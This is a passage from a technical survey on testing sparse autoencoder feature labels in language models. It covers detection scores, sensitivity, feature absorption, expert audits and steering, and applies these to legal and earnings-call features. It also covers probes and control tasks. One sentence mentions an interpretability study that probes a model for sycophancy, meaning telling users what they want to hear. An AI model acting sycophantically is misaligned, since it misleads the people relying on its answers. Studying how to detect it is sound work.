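In the usual test, another language model, the judge, receives a label and a set of passages and guesses which passages activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues developed several cheap versions of this test, and *DECODE*, a system for finding bad labels, uses three of them. The simplest is the detection score. Let $A$ be a set of passages that activate the feature and $N$ a set that don't, and let $J(z,x)$ be 1 if the judge, given label $z$, thinks that passage $x$ activates the feature, and 0 otherwise.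 With equal numbers of both kinds, the share of correct guesses is

$$\text{score}(z) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x\in A} J(z,x) + \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}\big(1-J(z,x)\big)\right)$$

A judge who guesses at random scores about 0.5.

Suppose a feature responds only to the words "warranty" and "hereby", and an explainer has labelled it "legal terms". The test uses ten passages that activate the feature, nine from contracts and one from a review of a dishwasher with a two-year warranty. It also uses ten random web pages that contain neither word, nine on topics like recipes and football and one about a court ruling. The judge predicts that the feature activates only on the nine contract passages and the court ruling. It is right about nine of the ten texts in each group, so the label scores 0.90.

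Now replace the ten random pages with ten passages from leases and court rulings that contain neither word. The judge says yes to all ten, and the score falls to 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. The label "the words 'warranty' and 'hereby'" would score 1.0 on both tests. (A study that picks its labels from a fixed list of finance topics could never arrive at that label.)

The other two scores in *DECODE* would only sometimes detect the mistake. For the fuzz score, the judge sees activating passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. A judge given the label "legal terms" will accept a mark on "hereby" and reject one on "the", and will err only when a random mark lands on another legal word, such as "indemnify". The embedding score, which doesn't use a judge, measures whether the label is closer in meaning to the activating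 passages than to the others, and "legal terms" is close in meaning to most contracts.

A high score isn't strong evidence that an autoencoder has learned more than a partly random one. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), labels for partly random autoencoders scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for trained ones.

### Precision and sensitivity

The invented label fails because the feature ignores most legal text. Two quantities separate this failure from the opposite one:

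$$\text{precision} = P(\text{text fits the label} \mid \text{feature active})$$

$$\text{sensitivity} = P(\text{feature active} \mid \text{text fits the label})$$

In the example, precision is 0.9, but sensitivity could be very low. If 6% of legal web passages contain "warranty" or "hereby", sensitivity is 0.06.

The detection score hardly registers this. If the judge applies the label correctly, the score is

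$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{precision} + 1 - r)$$

where $r$ is the share of non-activating passages that fit the label. Only 2% of all passages are legal, so $r$ stays at or below about 0.02 however many of them the feature ignores. A drop in sensitivity from 100% to 6% therefore lowers the score by less than 0.01.

A label's score on general web text may not carry over to earnings calls. One of the SAE-FiRE features has the label "financial terms and references to wealth or monetary values". If every passage that activates the feature fits this label, the label would score close to 1 on web text, where few other passages fit it. But most of an earnings call is about money. If 80% of the non-activating passages in the calls also fit the label, the same formula gives a score of $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.2) = 0.6$, and the label is little help in predicting which parts of a call activate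 the feature.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested sensitivity without using labels. For each feature, the researchers collected 15 short passages that activated it and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new texts of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity was the share of new texts that activated it. Their main test used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the layer that Zhang and colleagues used for earnings calls, but with a much larger dictionary of about a million features.

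Most of the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 were active on more than half of the new texts, but 82 (6%) were active on half or fewer, including 23 (2%) that were active on a fifth or fewer. The correlation between label score and sensitivity was only 0.24, so the label score is a poor guide to which features have this problem.

When generated texts failed to activate a feature, the cause seems to have been mostly the feature rather than bad imitations by GPT-4.1-mini. People compared texts with a feature's real examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its examples, close to the 83% for texts that did activate it.

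Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. This is a reason to use a smaller dictionary to measure how often a topic comes up, even though a larger one has more specific labels.

These figures may be too favourable for legal features. Tian and colleagues left out features with fewer than 15 activating passages in two million tokens, and features that often switched off when a passage was cut to about 21 tokens. The two rules excluded 79% of features in the million-feature dictionary. Feature 16137, labelled "terms related to legal and regulatory requirements in financial contexts", would be active on about 20 tokens in two million, so it might fail the first rule. A feature that depends on the definitions at the start of a contract would probably fail the second.

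A feature can also be sensitive to texts like its examples without being sensitive to texts that fit its label. The feature for "warranty" and "hereby" would do very well in this test despite its faulty label, because good imitations of its examples would contain those words. Tian and colleagues saw signs of this problem in early trials, where showing GPT-4.1-mini the automatic label made the texts it wrote less likely to activate the feature. They thought some labels were too general.

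### Exceptions that another feature covers

Absorption is one cause of low sensitivity. In Tian and colleagues' example, a mathematics feature stays off when a more specific algebra feature is on. The penalty on activation makes this more likely.

Take a contract feature and a warranty feature. Suppose the model represents contracts with a direction $\mathbf{p}$ and adds a second direction $\mathbf{q}$ when the clause is a warranty, so that its activity on a warranty clause is $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{q}$. Let both directions have length 1 and be at right angles. The autoencoder can rebuild this activity perfectly in two ways:

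- It can activate a contract feature with direction $\mathbf{p}$ and a warranty feature with direction $\mathbf{q}$. The penalty is $\lambda(1+1) = 2\lambda$.
- It can activate only a warranty feature whose direction is $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{q}$. That direction has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is about $1.41\lambda$.

A sparse autoencoder can represent a warranty clause with two active features, one for contracts and one for warranties, or with a single warranty feature that also carries the contract information. The single feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty, so training favours a contract feature that switches off on warranty clauses. Training a Top-K autoencoder has a similar effect, because the single feature uses one of the K places instead of two.

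A contract feature might be labeled "contract language" because it is active on leases, loans and employment agreements, even if a different feature is active in its place on warranty clauses. A company that spent half its earnings call on warranty claims could then get a low value for contract language. Deleting the contract feature might also lead a researcher to conclude that the model's answer doesn't depend on contracts when it does, because the other feature would still supply the contract direction on warranty clauses.

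*DECODE* gives an example from Gemma-2-9B of a feature with an arbitrary boundary. Feature 13143 is active on words that start with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which has its own feature, 13256. Each label looked faithful when read separately, and an expert found the problem only by reading the two features' examples side by side.

### How experts judged 16,384 features

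*DECODE* examines how often labels fail and whether the label or the feature causes the failure. It covers all 16,384 features of an autoencoder at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Each feature had 20 activating passages, drawn from all levels of activation, and three labels, one each from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each label had the three scores described above.

Three interpretability experts then sorted the features into five categories, each working separately for about two hours. A feature is "well-explained" if its labels match the pattern in its passages. "Missed syntax" means the labels leave out a shared surface pattern, such as a word or prefix, and "missed context" means they leave out a shared topic or tone. "Noisy activation" means the passages have no coherent pattern. "Incoherent splitting" covers pairs like the "sta" and "state" features.

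| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | 8,403 (51%) | 7,567 (46%) | 7,319 (45%) |
| Noisy activation | 7,123 (43%) | 7,369 (45%) | 7,613 (46%) |
| Missed context | 731 (4%) | 243 (1%) | 590 (4%) |
| Missed syntax | 70 (0.4%) | 1,187 (7%) | 820 (5%) |
| Incoherent splitting | 57 (0.3%) | 18 (0.1%) | 42 (0.3%) |

By these figures, only about half of the features have a label that describes them well. Most of the rest have no consistent pattern to describe, so rewriting their labels would not help. The label "legal terms" for the "warranty" and "hereby" feature would miss the feature's syntax, which one of the experts said is easier to overlook than meaning.

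The percentages are uncertain because the experts personally gave a final category to only 88, 85 and 106 features. A classifier trained on their decisions sorted the remaining 16,000 or so. To check the results, one of the researchers categorised 233 features again, with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The measure of agreement was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories, where 1 is a perfect match. The experts' own decisions scored between 0.60 and 0.65, and the classifier's only 0.23 to 0.29. The 233 features were unusually hard cases, and the check relies largely on one person's judgement. Still, the counts for missed syntax run from 70 to 1,187, so we can conclude very little from the smaller categories. The large share of noisy features is more believable because all three experts found it.

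The check also included a simple rule that used automatic measures, mainly the label scores, instead of human judgement. The rule classed 58% of the noisy features as well explained and only 10% as noisy. The experts correctly identified between 67% and 87% of the noisy features. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a label because it has a good score.

Human experts can also misjudge whether a label fits. The second expert read the summary of the labels before the passages. For feature 10361 the summary was "missing", and the expert at first found few passages that matched. On a second look, phrases such as "citation omitted" seemed to fit, and the expert changed the verdict to well-explained. The researchers suspect that reading the summary first influenced this decision and two others. The two experts who began with the passages did not show this pattern. Readers of a table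 of features with legal or financial labels usually see the labels but not the passages.

### Trying to refute a label

The invented label "legal terms" did well when tested against recipes and badly when tested against leases. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) deliberately test labels on difficult passages. They argue that automatic labels tend to be too broad and to overlook features with several meanings, so they look for sentences that resemble a feature's examples but don't activate it, and check whether the label wrongly covers them. They also improved the quality of labels by revising them step by step and writing them as a set of separate components. For the example feature, the components might be "the word 'warranty', in any context" and "the word 'hereby'".

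Ma and Sojoudi later studied features that other researchers had linked to reasoning. Researchers usually find such features by comparing their activations on step-by-step solutions with those on ordinary text. But solutions also contain more words like "wait", "first" and "therefore", so a feature that detects one of those words would also pass this comparison.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each they took the 100 features that differed most between reasoning and ordinary text, and listed the words that activated each one most strongly. They then inserted a few of those words into 500 ordinary passages, for example three single words or one three-word phrase. The effect size was

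$$d = \frac{\text{mean activation with the words} - \text{mean activation without}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

They tried eight ways of inserting the words and counted the one with the largest effect. Depending on the combination, between 45% and 90% of the features responded with a $d$ of at least 0.2. That threshold is low, and even a feature that followed reasoning might respond slightly to "therefore". In the 14 combinations of their main experiments, between 23% and 66% of the features responded strongly, with a $d$ of at least 0.8, which is better evidence that the words alone activate the feature.

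For features that didn't respond to inserted words, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro guess what each one detected and write counterexamples. Some contained no reasoning but were meant to activate the feature. Others reworded its strongest examples, keeping the reasoning, and were meant to leave it inactive. They examined 248 features and judged none to be a genuine reasoning feature. One was active when a solution dealt with parts of a problem in turn, but also on advice to wrap plates "separately" and cups "individually". Another was active on a division problem about sharing bananas, but not when the same calculation was written without "I need to" and "I should".

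The standard was strict enough that a feature that followed reasoning imperfectly could fail. Gemini had up to ten rounds, with five attempts at each kind of counterexample per round, and the search could end after three successes of each kind. Some of the texts supposedly without reasoning are also debatable. In one, a person works out whether a car's tyres are properly inflated by looking for the recommended pressure on the door, which many people would call reasoning. The rewordings are more convincing, because they keep the reasoning and the feature is almost off.

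Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect features for cue words. They write the model's activity on a reasoning text as

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

where $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the direction for a cue word, the same in every text, and $\mathbf{g}$ is everything that varies with how the reasoning is worded, spread at random over many other directions. An idealised autoencoder with penalty $\lambda$ shrinks each component by $\lambda/2$ and drops any component smaller than that. Suppose $a = b = 1$, there are 100 other directions and $\lambda = 0.4$. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared size. The other components are typically around 0.1, below the cut-off of 0.2, and by their theorem at most about 5% of the total squared size survives.

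Legal language seems likely to have the same problem, since "hereby" is always the same word, while there are many ways to impose a duty. But this argument depends on the model having no single direction for the concept. If Gemma had one direction for "this sentence imposes a duty" that was active whatever the wording, an autoencoder could keep it as easily as the one for "hereby". It would take experiments to find out whether Gemma has such a direction.

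### The defence by steering

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, defend reasoning features with a different kind of evidence. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a version of Llama trained to reason at length before answering. They chose ten words the model uses while reasoning and ranked 65,536 features by how strongly each one activated around those words. They then inspected the top 200 and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

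The researchers then amplified features while the model solved problems. After a first round on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, they tested the nine features that had done best and one that had shortened the answers. They report that seven of the ten gave consistent improvements. The best feature raised the score on the 30-problem AIME 2024 contest from 53.3% to 66.7%, and on GPQA Diamond, a science test, from 50% to 53%. Another feature made the reasoning up to 20.5% longer.

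With the best of several features, the model solved four more AIME problems, and chance could explain much of that gain. The gains on MATH-500 come partly from choosing features that had already done well on it. The baseline was the unsteered model, and amplifying unrelated features by the same amount would show whether the gains depend on these particular features.

Steering could produce real gains even if the feature represents only a word. Steering with a feature that detects "wait" may make the model write "wait" more often. A model trained to check its work after writing "wait" would then check more and sometimes catch a mistake. Galichin and colleagues have evidence for the fourth claim in the chain, that changing the feature changes the output, while Ma and colleagues dispute the second.

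Galichin and colleagues also trained autoencoders on the ordinary Llama model and on the reasoning model, and looked for matching features. None of the 46 features had a match in the ordinary model, and only 4% did when that model's autoencoder received further training on texts full of reasoning words. With both the reasoning model and the reasoning texts, 51% or 60% had a match, depending on the order of training. A feature that only detects "wait" should have appeared in the ordinary model too once the texts contained the word often enough. The reasoning model may therefore represent more at these words than the words themselves, though the matching method can miss features whose direction changed during training.

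Ma and colleagues used the same autoencoder in part of their study, and between 59% and 77% of the features they selected there responded to inserted words. They selected features by a different method, so these may not be the 46 that Galichin and colleagues defend. They also tried steering with three features of Gemma-3-12B. None improved the results, and one cut the GPQA score from 37.9% to 13.6%. They summarise the changes as minimal or negative. Guessing on this four-choice test would score 25%, so steering with that feature probably disrupted the answers altogether. The drop is therefore weak evidence of what the feature represents.

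### The same test for "conditional phrases"

SAE-FiRE labels one Gemma-2-9B feature "conditional phrases and expressions of uncertainty". Zhang and colleagues did not run a word-insertion test on the feature. To run one, a researcher would find the words that activate the feature most, perhaps "if", "unless" and "might", and insert them into passages about last quarter's sales.

If the feature became active, that would not refute the first half of the label, because "if" is a normal part of a conditional phrase. It would cast doubt on the second half, which is the part an investor cares about. Four kinds of sentence would separate the two readings:

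| Sentence | A detector of "if" | A feature for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| If rates rise again, our margins might suffer. | Active | Active |
| If you have a question, press star one. | Active | Inactive |
| Nobody here can tell where prices are heading. | Inactive | Active |
| Sales in Europe grew by 4%. | Inactive | Inactive |

The second sentence matters because telephone operators say something like it on almost every call, often several times. If its output is summed over the call, a detector of "if" would partly count the operator's instructions. The detector might still help predict earnings, but only as a proxy.

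If inserting the words had no effect, the next step would be to reword the feature's strongest examples, as Ma and colleagues did. "If demand falls, we will close the plant" could become "A fall in demand will lead us to close the plant". If the feature then stopped activating, it would depend on the wording. The results for reasoning features make some dependence on words likely here too, but measuring how much would require tests on the earnings calls.

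### Labels for what a feature promotes

All of these tests concern the texts that activate a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also wrote labels from the output side, in two ways. The first compares the feature's direction $\mathbf{v}_f$ with the model's vocabulary, much like the list of favoured tokens on Neuronpedia:

$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v}_f)$$

The first method rescales the feature's direction with LayerNorm and multiplies it by the matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every token. An explainer then writes a label from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. The second method amplifies the feature on 32 random texts and records which tokens' logits change most, so it includes the effect of the later layers.

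Researchers gave every label two tests. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to its label and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average than the other five. In the output test, the model being studied continued short openings such as "I think" while the researchers amplified the feature, then did the same for two random features. A judge picked which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Labels based on texts that activate the feature usually did better on the input test, while those based on outputs usually did better on the output test. Combining the two kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both.

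The researchers then compared both labels by hand for 100 features of Gemma-2-2B. The labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they described different aspects that made sense together, as with the feature that is active on business text and promotes the concept of war. For another 23%, the output label was a broader version of the other label. For 13%, the two had no clear relation. The comparison used only labels that had passed both tests, so disagreement may be more common among features in general.

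One of the 100 features had the input label "references to political events and milestones", but the tokens it promoted were about days, weeks and months. SAE-FiRE has a feature with a similar label, "terms related to political processes and events". If that feature also promoted dates, this would not affect the earnings classifier, because a logistic regression on activations never uses the decoder direction, so the input label is the relevant one. But if the language model wrote the forecast itself, a label about politics would be misleading, because the later layers would receive something closer to a date.

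A label can be tested against the texts that activate a feature or against the effects of intervening on the feature, and a good score on one kind of test doesn't make up for skipping the other. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that Paulo and colleagues found a negative correlation between several scores based on activating texts and one based on intervention. Features whose labels score well on activating texts, the more common kind of test, may therefore be harder than most to describe by their effects.

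Output labels can also reveal gaps in the sample of texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features that Neuronpedia listed as dead, meaning that no text in its sample had activated them, and wrote prompts from the tokens that these features promote or suppress. The prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream, and a single token was often enough. A legal feature that looks dead, or seems to have only one narrow use, may activate on texts that a general web sample lacks.

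A newer method labels a feature from its decoder direction instead of from the sample. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, insert this direction into a language model and train the model's later layers to describe it in words. The trained model can also describe features it was not trained on, including those of other autoencoders. Its descriptions still need the same tests as any other label.

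## Features compared with legal factors defined by experts

Most of the studies so far start with features and then look for words to describe them. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, instead started with legal concepts that experts had already defined and looked for features that track each one. Because the definitions came first, nobody could adjust them to suit a feature.

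### The 26 factors and the passages

The concepts come from American trade-secret law, where one company (the plaintiff) claims that another (the defendant) wrongly took its confidential business information. CATO, a program from the 1990s for teaching legal argument, describes such disputes with 26 factors. Each factor is a typical pattern of facts that favours one side without settling the case. For example, the plaintiff has a stronger case if it took security measures, and a weaker one if anyone could have learned the secret by reverse engineering, such as by taking the product apart. A factor is more abstract than a bare fact (the formula was in a locked safe) but less abstract than a legal conclusion (the formula was a trade secret).

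Real cases usually contain several factors, so Zhang and Ashley used generated passages with one main factor each. Hy3, a language model from Tencent, wrote passages of two to four sentences set in various industries. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then marked each passage for all 26 factors, and Claude Haiku 4.5 settled disagreements. Zhang and Ashley kept a passage only if these checks confirmed its intended factor and any other factor in it followed from that one. This left 6,992 passages with a factor, 217 to 324 per factor, and 901 with none. Human judgement matched the models' marks on 217 of 220 random passages audited with those marks hidden.

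They ran the passages through Gemma-2-2B and two open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. They averaged each feature's activation over all of a passage's tokens except the first. They used about half of the passages to rank the features by how well each one separated passages with a given factor from the others, and to fit a logistic regression that predicted the factor from the best feature or the best five. They tested the regressions on the other half.

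The table gives the average AUC over the 26 factors at the middle of the three layers examined. AUC is the chance that a passage with the factor scores higher than one without it.

| Input to the readout | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five random features | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.578 |
| Best single feature | 0.944 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| Best five features | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.986 |

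A classifier that used the model's full activity did better still, with an AUC of at least 0.998 for every factor at its best layer. The hardest factor for a single feature was the defendant's use of materials under confidentiality restrictions, with an AUC of 0.861 in Qwen3-1.7B. Using five features raised the AUC to 0.970.

The choice of features was fairly stable. Zhang and Ashley resampled the training passages for Qwen3-8B three times and compared the resulting sets of five features. They measured the overlap between two sets by dividing the number of shared features by the number of distinct features in both sets combined, so two sets that share four features have an overlap of 4/6, or 0.67. For 22 of the 26 factors, the average overlap reached their threshold of 0.6, so the sets usually had about four features in common.

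The random features are a weak comparison because Zhang and Ashley drew them from the whole dictionary, including features that never activated. The Qwen autoencoders allow 100 active features per token, so a passage of 60 tokens can activate at most 6,000 of the 65,536 features for Qwen3-8B. Most random features will therefore be inactive on the passage and provide no basis for ranking. A matched control would use random features that are active about as often as the selected ones.

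A high AUC can also occur alongside many false alarms when a factor is rare. For each factor, about 135 test passages contain it and about 3,800 do not. With an AUC of about 0.95, a typical cut-off might correctly flag 88% of the passages with the factor and wrongly flag 12% of the others, giving about 119 correct flags and 456 wrong ones. Zhang and Ashley acknowledge that measures at a fixed cut-off would be a useful addition.

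### The words are enough

Zhang and Ashley also trained a classifier that used no language model, only the words and pairs of adjacent words in each passage. It used TF-IDF, a standard way of weighting word counts. The usual weight of word $w$ in passage $d$ is

$$\text{weight}(w,d) = \text{count of } w \text{ in } d \times \log\frac{N}{n_w}$$

where $N$ is the number of passages and $n_w$ is the number that contain the word. A word such as "the" gets a weight near zero, while a rare word such as "disassembled" gets a high one. This classifier knows nothing about who did what to whom, but its AUC was also nearly perfect.

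The paper's examples suggest why. Four passages illustrate the factor that the plaintiff took no security measures. They differ in industry, kind of information or style, but three contain "on a shared drive with no access controls". A feature that responded to "no access controls" would do very well on such passages without representing anything about the plaintiff's legal position.

Testing on new passages doesn't solve this problem if the same model wrote them in the same way. In a study of spam detection, *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) used gpt-4o-mini to generate extra examples from one to ten real spam emails. Doubling the number of examples improved detection of real spam, but multiplying it by 10 or 20 made detection worse. They suspected that the classifiers had begun to learn the generator's style. In the trade-secret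 study, a readout that had learned the phrases Hy3 often uses for a factor would still score well, because the test passages contain those phrases too.

A feature that tracked only words and one that followed the legal factor itself would both score highly on this test, so the success of word counts doesn't show that the features track only words. Zhang and Ashley make the same point about their results for the full activity.

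### "Could be" and "was" reverse-engineered

CATO has one factor for information that someone could learn by reverse engineering and another for information that the defendant did learn that way. The difference can decide a case, since American law generally treats reverse engineering as a lawful way to learn a secret. For example, a company that stole the drawings of a pump could argue that the design was hardly secret because anyone could have taken the pump apart, but not that it obtained the design lawfully.

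In Qwen3-1.7B, feature 20148 at layer 7 was the best single feature for both factors. Its AUC for actual reverse engineering was 0.951, but this doesn't show that it distinguishes the two factors, because a feature that couldn't distinguish them at all could score even higher.

Suppose a feature is equally active on both kinds of passage and silent on everything else. To compute its AUC for actual reverse engineering, we compare those passages with about 3,800 others. About 135 of these say only that reverse engineering was possible, so the feature ties with them and gets half credit. It wins all the other comparisons:

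$$\text{AUC} \approx \frac{3{,}665 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 135}{3{,}800} \approx 0.98$$

The opposite error, mistaking actual reverse engineering for possible reverse engineering, would not count against a feature. When testing for possible reverse engineering, Zhang and Ashley left out passages whose factors imply it, presumably including those where the defendant had actually done it.

An automatic label for feature 20148 might well be "reverse engineering of products", which could be accurate and get a high detection score. But a lawyer who saw that label next to a prediction might think it meant the defendant had reverse-engineered the product, which the feature's activation may not establish. The study doesn't directly compare the feature's activation on the two kinds of passage, so the activation may be stronger on one of them.

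In the other two models, the best feature differs between the two factors. This doesn't show that those features distinguish the factors, because the same arithmetic applies.

A classifier that uses the model's full activity can separate passages about actual reverse engineering from passages about possible reverse engineering. Its AUC for actual reverse engineering was at least 0.998 at the best layer. Even if all its errors involved passages about possible reverse engineering, it would still rank the two kinds correctly more than 90% of the time. It might rely on a difference in wording, such as "could" versus "did". Still, the full activity contains information that separates the factors, and someone who looked only at the best feature might miss it.

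### Changing the fact and keeping the words

Zhang and Ashley propose a better test, with contrastive passages that change the legal facts but not the wording. They suggest, for example, having someone other than the plaintiff take the security measures, or including access restrictions that have no legal significance, such as a lock on the staff car park. The first two passages below are an invented pair that follows the first suggestion, and the other two apply the same idea to reverse engineering.

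| Passage | Factor | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Halden sued Corvane for copying its coating formula. Halden had kept the formula in a locked safe. | Plaintiff took security measures | Yes |
| Corvane sued Halden for copying its coating formula. Halden had kept the formula in a locked safe. | Plaintiff took security measures | No |
| Anyone could learn the design of Vela's pump by taking it apart. Orrin learned it by taking the pump apart, not by copying Vela's drawings. | Defendant reverse-engineered the product | Yes |
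| Anyone could learn the design of Vela's pump by taking it apart. Orrin learned it by copying Vela's drawings, not by taking the pump apart. | Defendant reverse-engineered the product | No |

Both passages in each pair contain exactly the same words, so a classifier based on single words must give them the same score. Pairs of adjacent words do differ ("Halden sued" against "Corvane sued"), but these help a classifier little if the names change from one pair to the next. The phrasing should vary too, so that no classifier can learn that "apart, not" indicates a yes.

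The score is the percentage of pairs in which the readout gives the higher value to the passage with the factor. Guessing would average 50%, and would usually score between 40% and 60% on 100 pairs. If feature 20148 got 52 of 100 pairs right, it should be labeled only "reverse engineering". If it got 95 right, it would be sensitive to what the defendant did and not only to the topic.

A poor score would be evidence against the feature, but the model might still represent the distinction. It could represent "locked safe" with one feature and "this company is the plaintiff" with another, and combine them in a later layer. Running the full-activity classifier on the same pairs at several layers would help show whether the distinction was missing or stored elsewhere. *LinguaLens* has used this general approach, with a large set of counterfactual examples, to study SAE features for grammar and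 meaning in Chinese and English.

### SAE features against ordinary probes

A probe is a simple classifier used to predict some property from a model's activity. Unlike the SAE-FiRE team, Zhang and Ashley compared five features with a probe on the full activity, averaged over the same tokens. The probe did slightly better, as is usual in such comparisons.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran the 113-task evaluation that Peng and colleagues summarise. They simulated a researcher who tries several kinds of probe, picks the one that does best on validation data, and runs it on test data. When they added SAE probes to the options, the researcher would have chosen one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes also didn't help when training examples were scarce, one class was rare or some training answers were wrong.

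They also examined why an earlier comparison had favoured SAE probes. The SAE probe outperformed the ordinary probe on 19.6% of datasets when it could use each feature's largest activation anywhere in the text and the ordinary probe could use only the last token. This fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probe could also use the whole text.

Newer work has not changed this conclusion much. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces autoencoders that beat earlier ones on another benchmark but are only marginally better on the 113 tasks. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activity in which the true features are known, so the results don't depend on anyone's interpretation. Ordinary probes detected the true features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best autoencoder reached about 0.88.

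The main argument for SAE probes is that people can inspect their parts. In *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), an SAE probe for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was less accurate than an ordinary probe. The SAE probe had a few large weights and many near zero, while the ordinary probe spread its weight over thousands of numbers. A lawyer could check five features against the definition of a legal factor, but not 4,096 unlabelled numbers.

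A feature's label is not enough to show what the feature detects. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, because the feature was active only on the English phrase. A feature for "nondisclosure agreement" might fail in the same way on a contract that uses the term "duty of confidence" instead.

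A third feature distinguished text written by ChatGPT from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts in the dataset more often ended with a full stop, and the human texts with a space. Zhang and Ashley point out that some of the trade-secret passages with and without a factor differ in length. That difference could raise some of their scores in a similar way. Kantamneni and colleagues found the same punctuation problem with an ordinary probe, so finding it didn't require an autoencoder.

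### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

If a feature passed the contrastive test, we would know that the model's activity distinguishes the plaintiff's security measures from the defendant's, but not whether the model relies on that distinction when asked who should win. Researchers who study probes have worked on this problem since before SAEs became common.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from an older language model called ELMo. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word appeared. No model has any reason to represent these random assignments, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its answer. They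 defined selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network was 97.3% accurate on the real task but 92.8% on the control, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes would have seemed equally informative from their accuracy on the real task alone.

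Researchers still use such controls, adapting them to the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes might succeed just by detecting how far the model is through a chain of reasoning. The control shuffles the correct answers among states at the same position, so a probe that relies only on position would do equally well with real and shuffled answers. The probes' AUC was higher with the real answers, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another.

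The trade-secret study has no control task, but this design would suit it. A researcher could take all the passages about reverse engineering and shuffle the marks for whether the defendant had done it. A feature that detected only the topic would have an AUC of about 0.98 on both the true and the shuffled marks.

Controls of this kind test what a probe can read from a model. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether the model needs that information. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with any answer. A probe could still read the tense of new sentences from the network with 82.79% accuracy, compared with 82.93% for a network trained on ordinary data and 50% for guessing.

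Much of this information came from the networks' initial word representations, which other researchers had trained on general text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random representations instead, the accuracies fell to 63.07% and 63.75%, still above chance and about the same whether or not tense could have been useful. A large language model was trained on many texts that mention reverse engineering, so its activity very likely holds some trace of the topic, even if the model doesn't use that trace when judging a dispute.

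Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use more directly by removing information from BERT, an early language model from Google, and measuring how well it still predicted words. They first trained a linear probe for a property. If $\mathbf{w}$ is the direction the probe relies on, the following step removes it from the activity $\mathbf{h}$:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}}{\|\mathbf{w}\|^2}\,\mathbf{w}$$

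They then trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common value. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The figures below are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest value | Word prediction before removal | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
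|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.50 | 13.22 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 93.53 | 86.09 | 94.00 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 59.25 | 94.00 | 94.21 | 93.75 |

A probe could easily detect where phrases start, but removing that information did not hurt the model's performance. Removing part-of-speech information hurt it severely. However, this meant removing so many directions that removing as many at random also lowered performance by almost 38 points. Without this control, the effect of losing part-of-speech information would have looked larger than it was. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had no clear relation to how much removing a property affected performance (p = 0.871).

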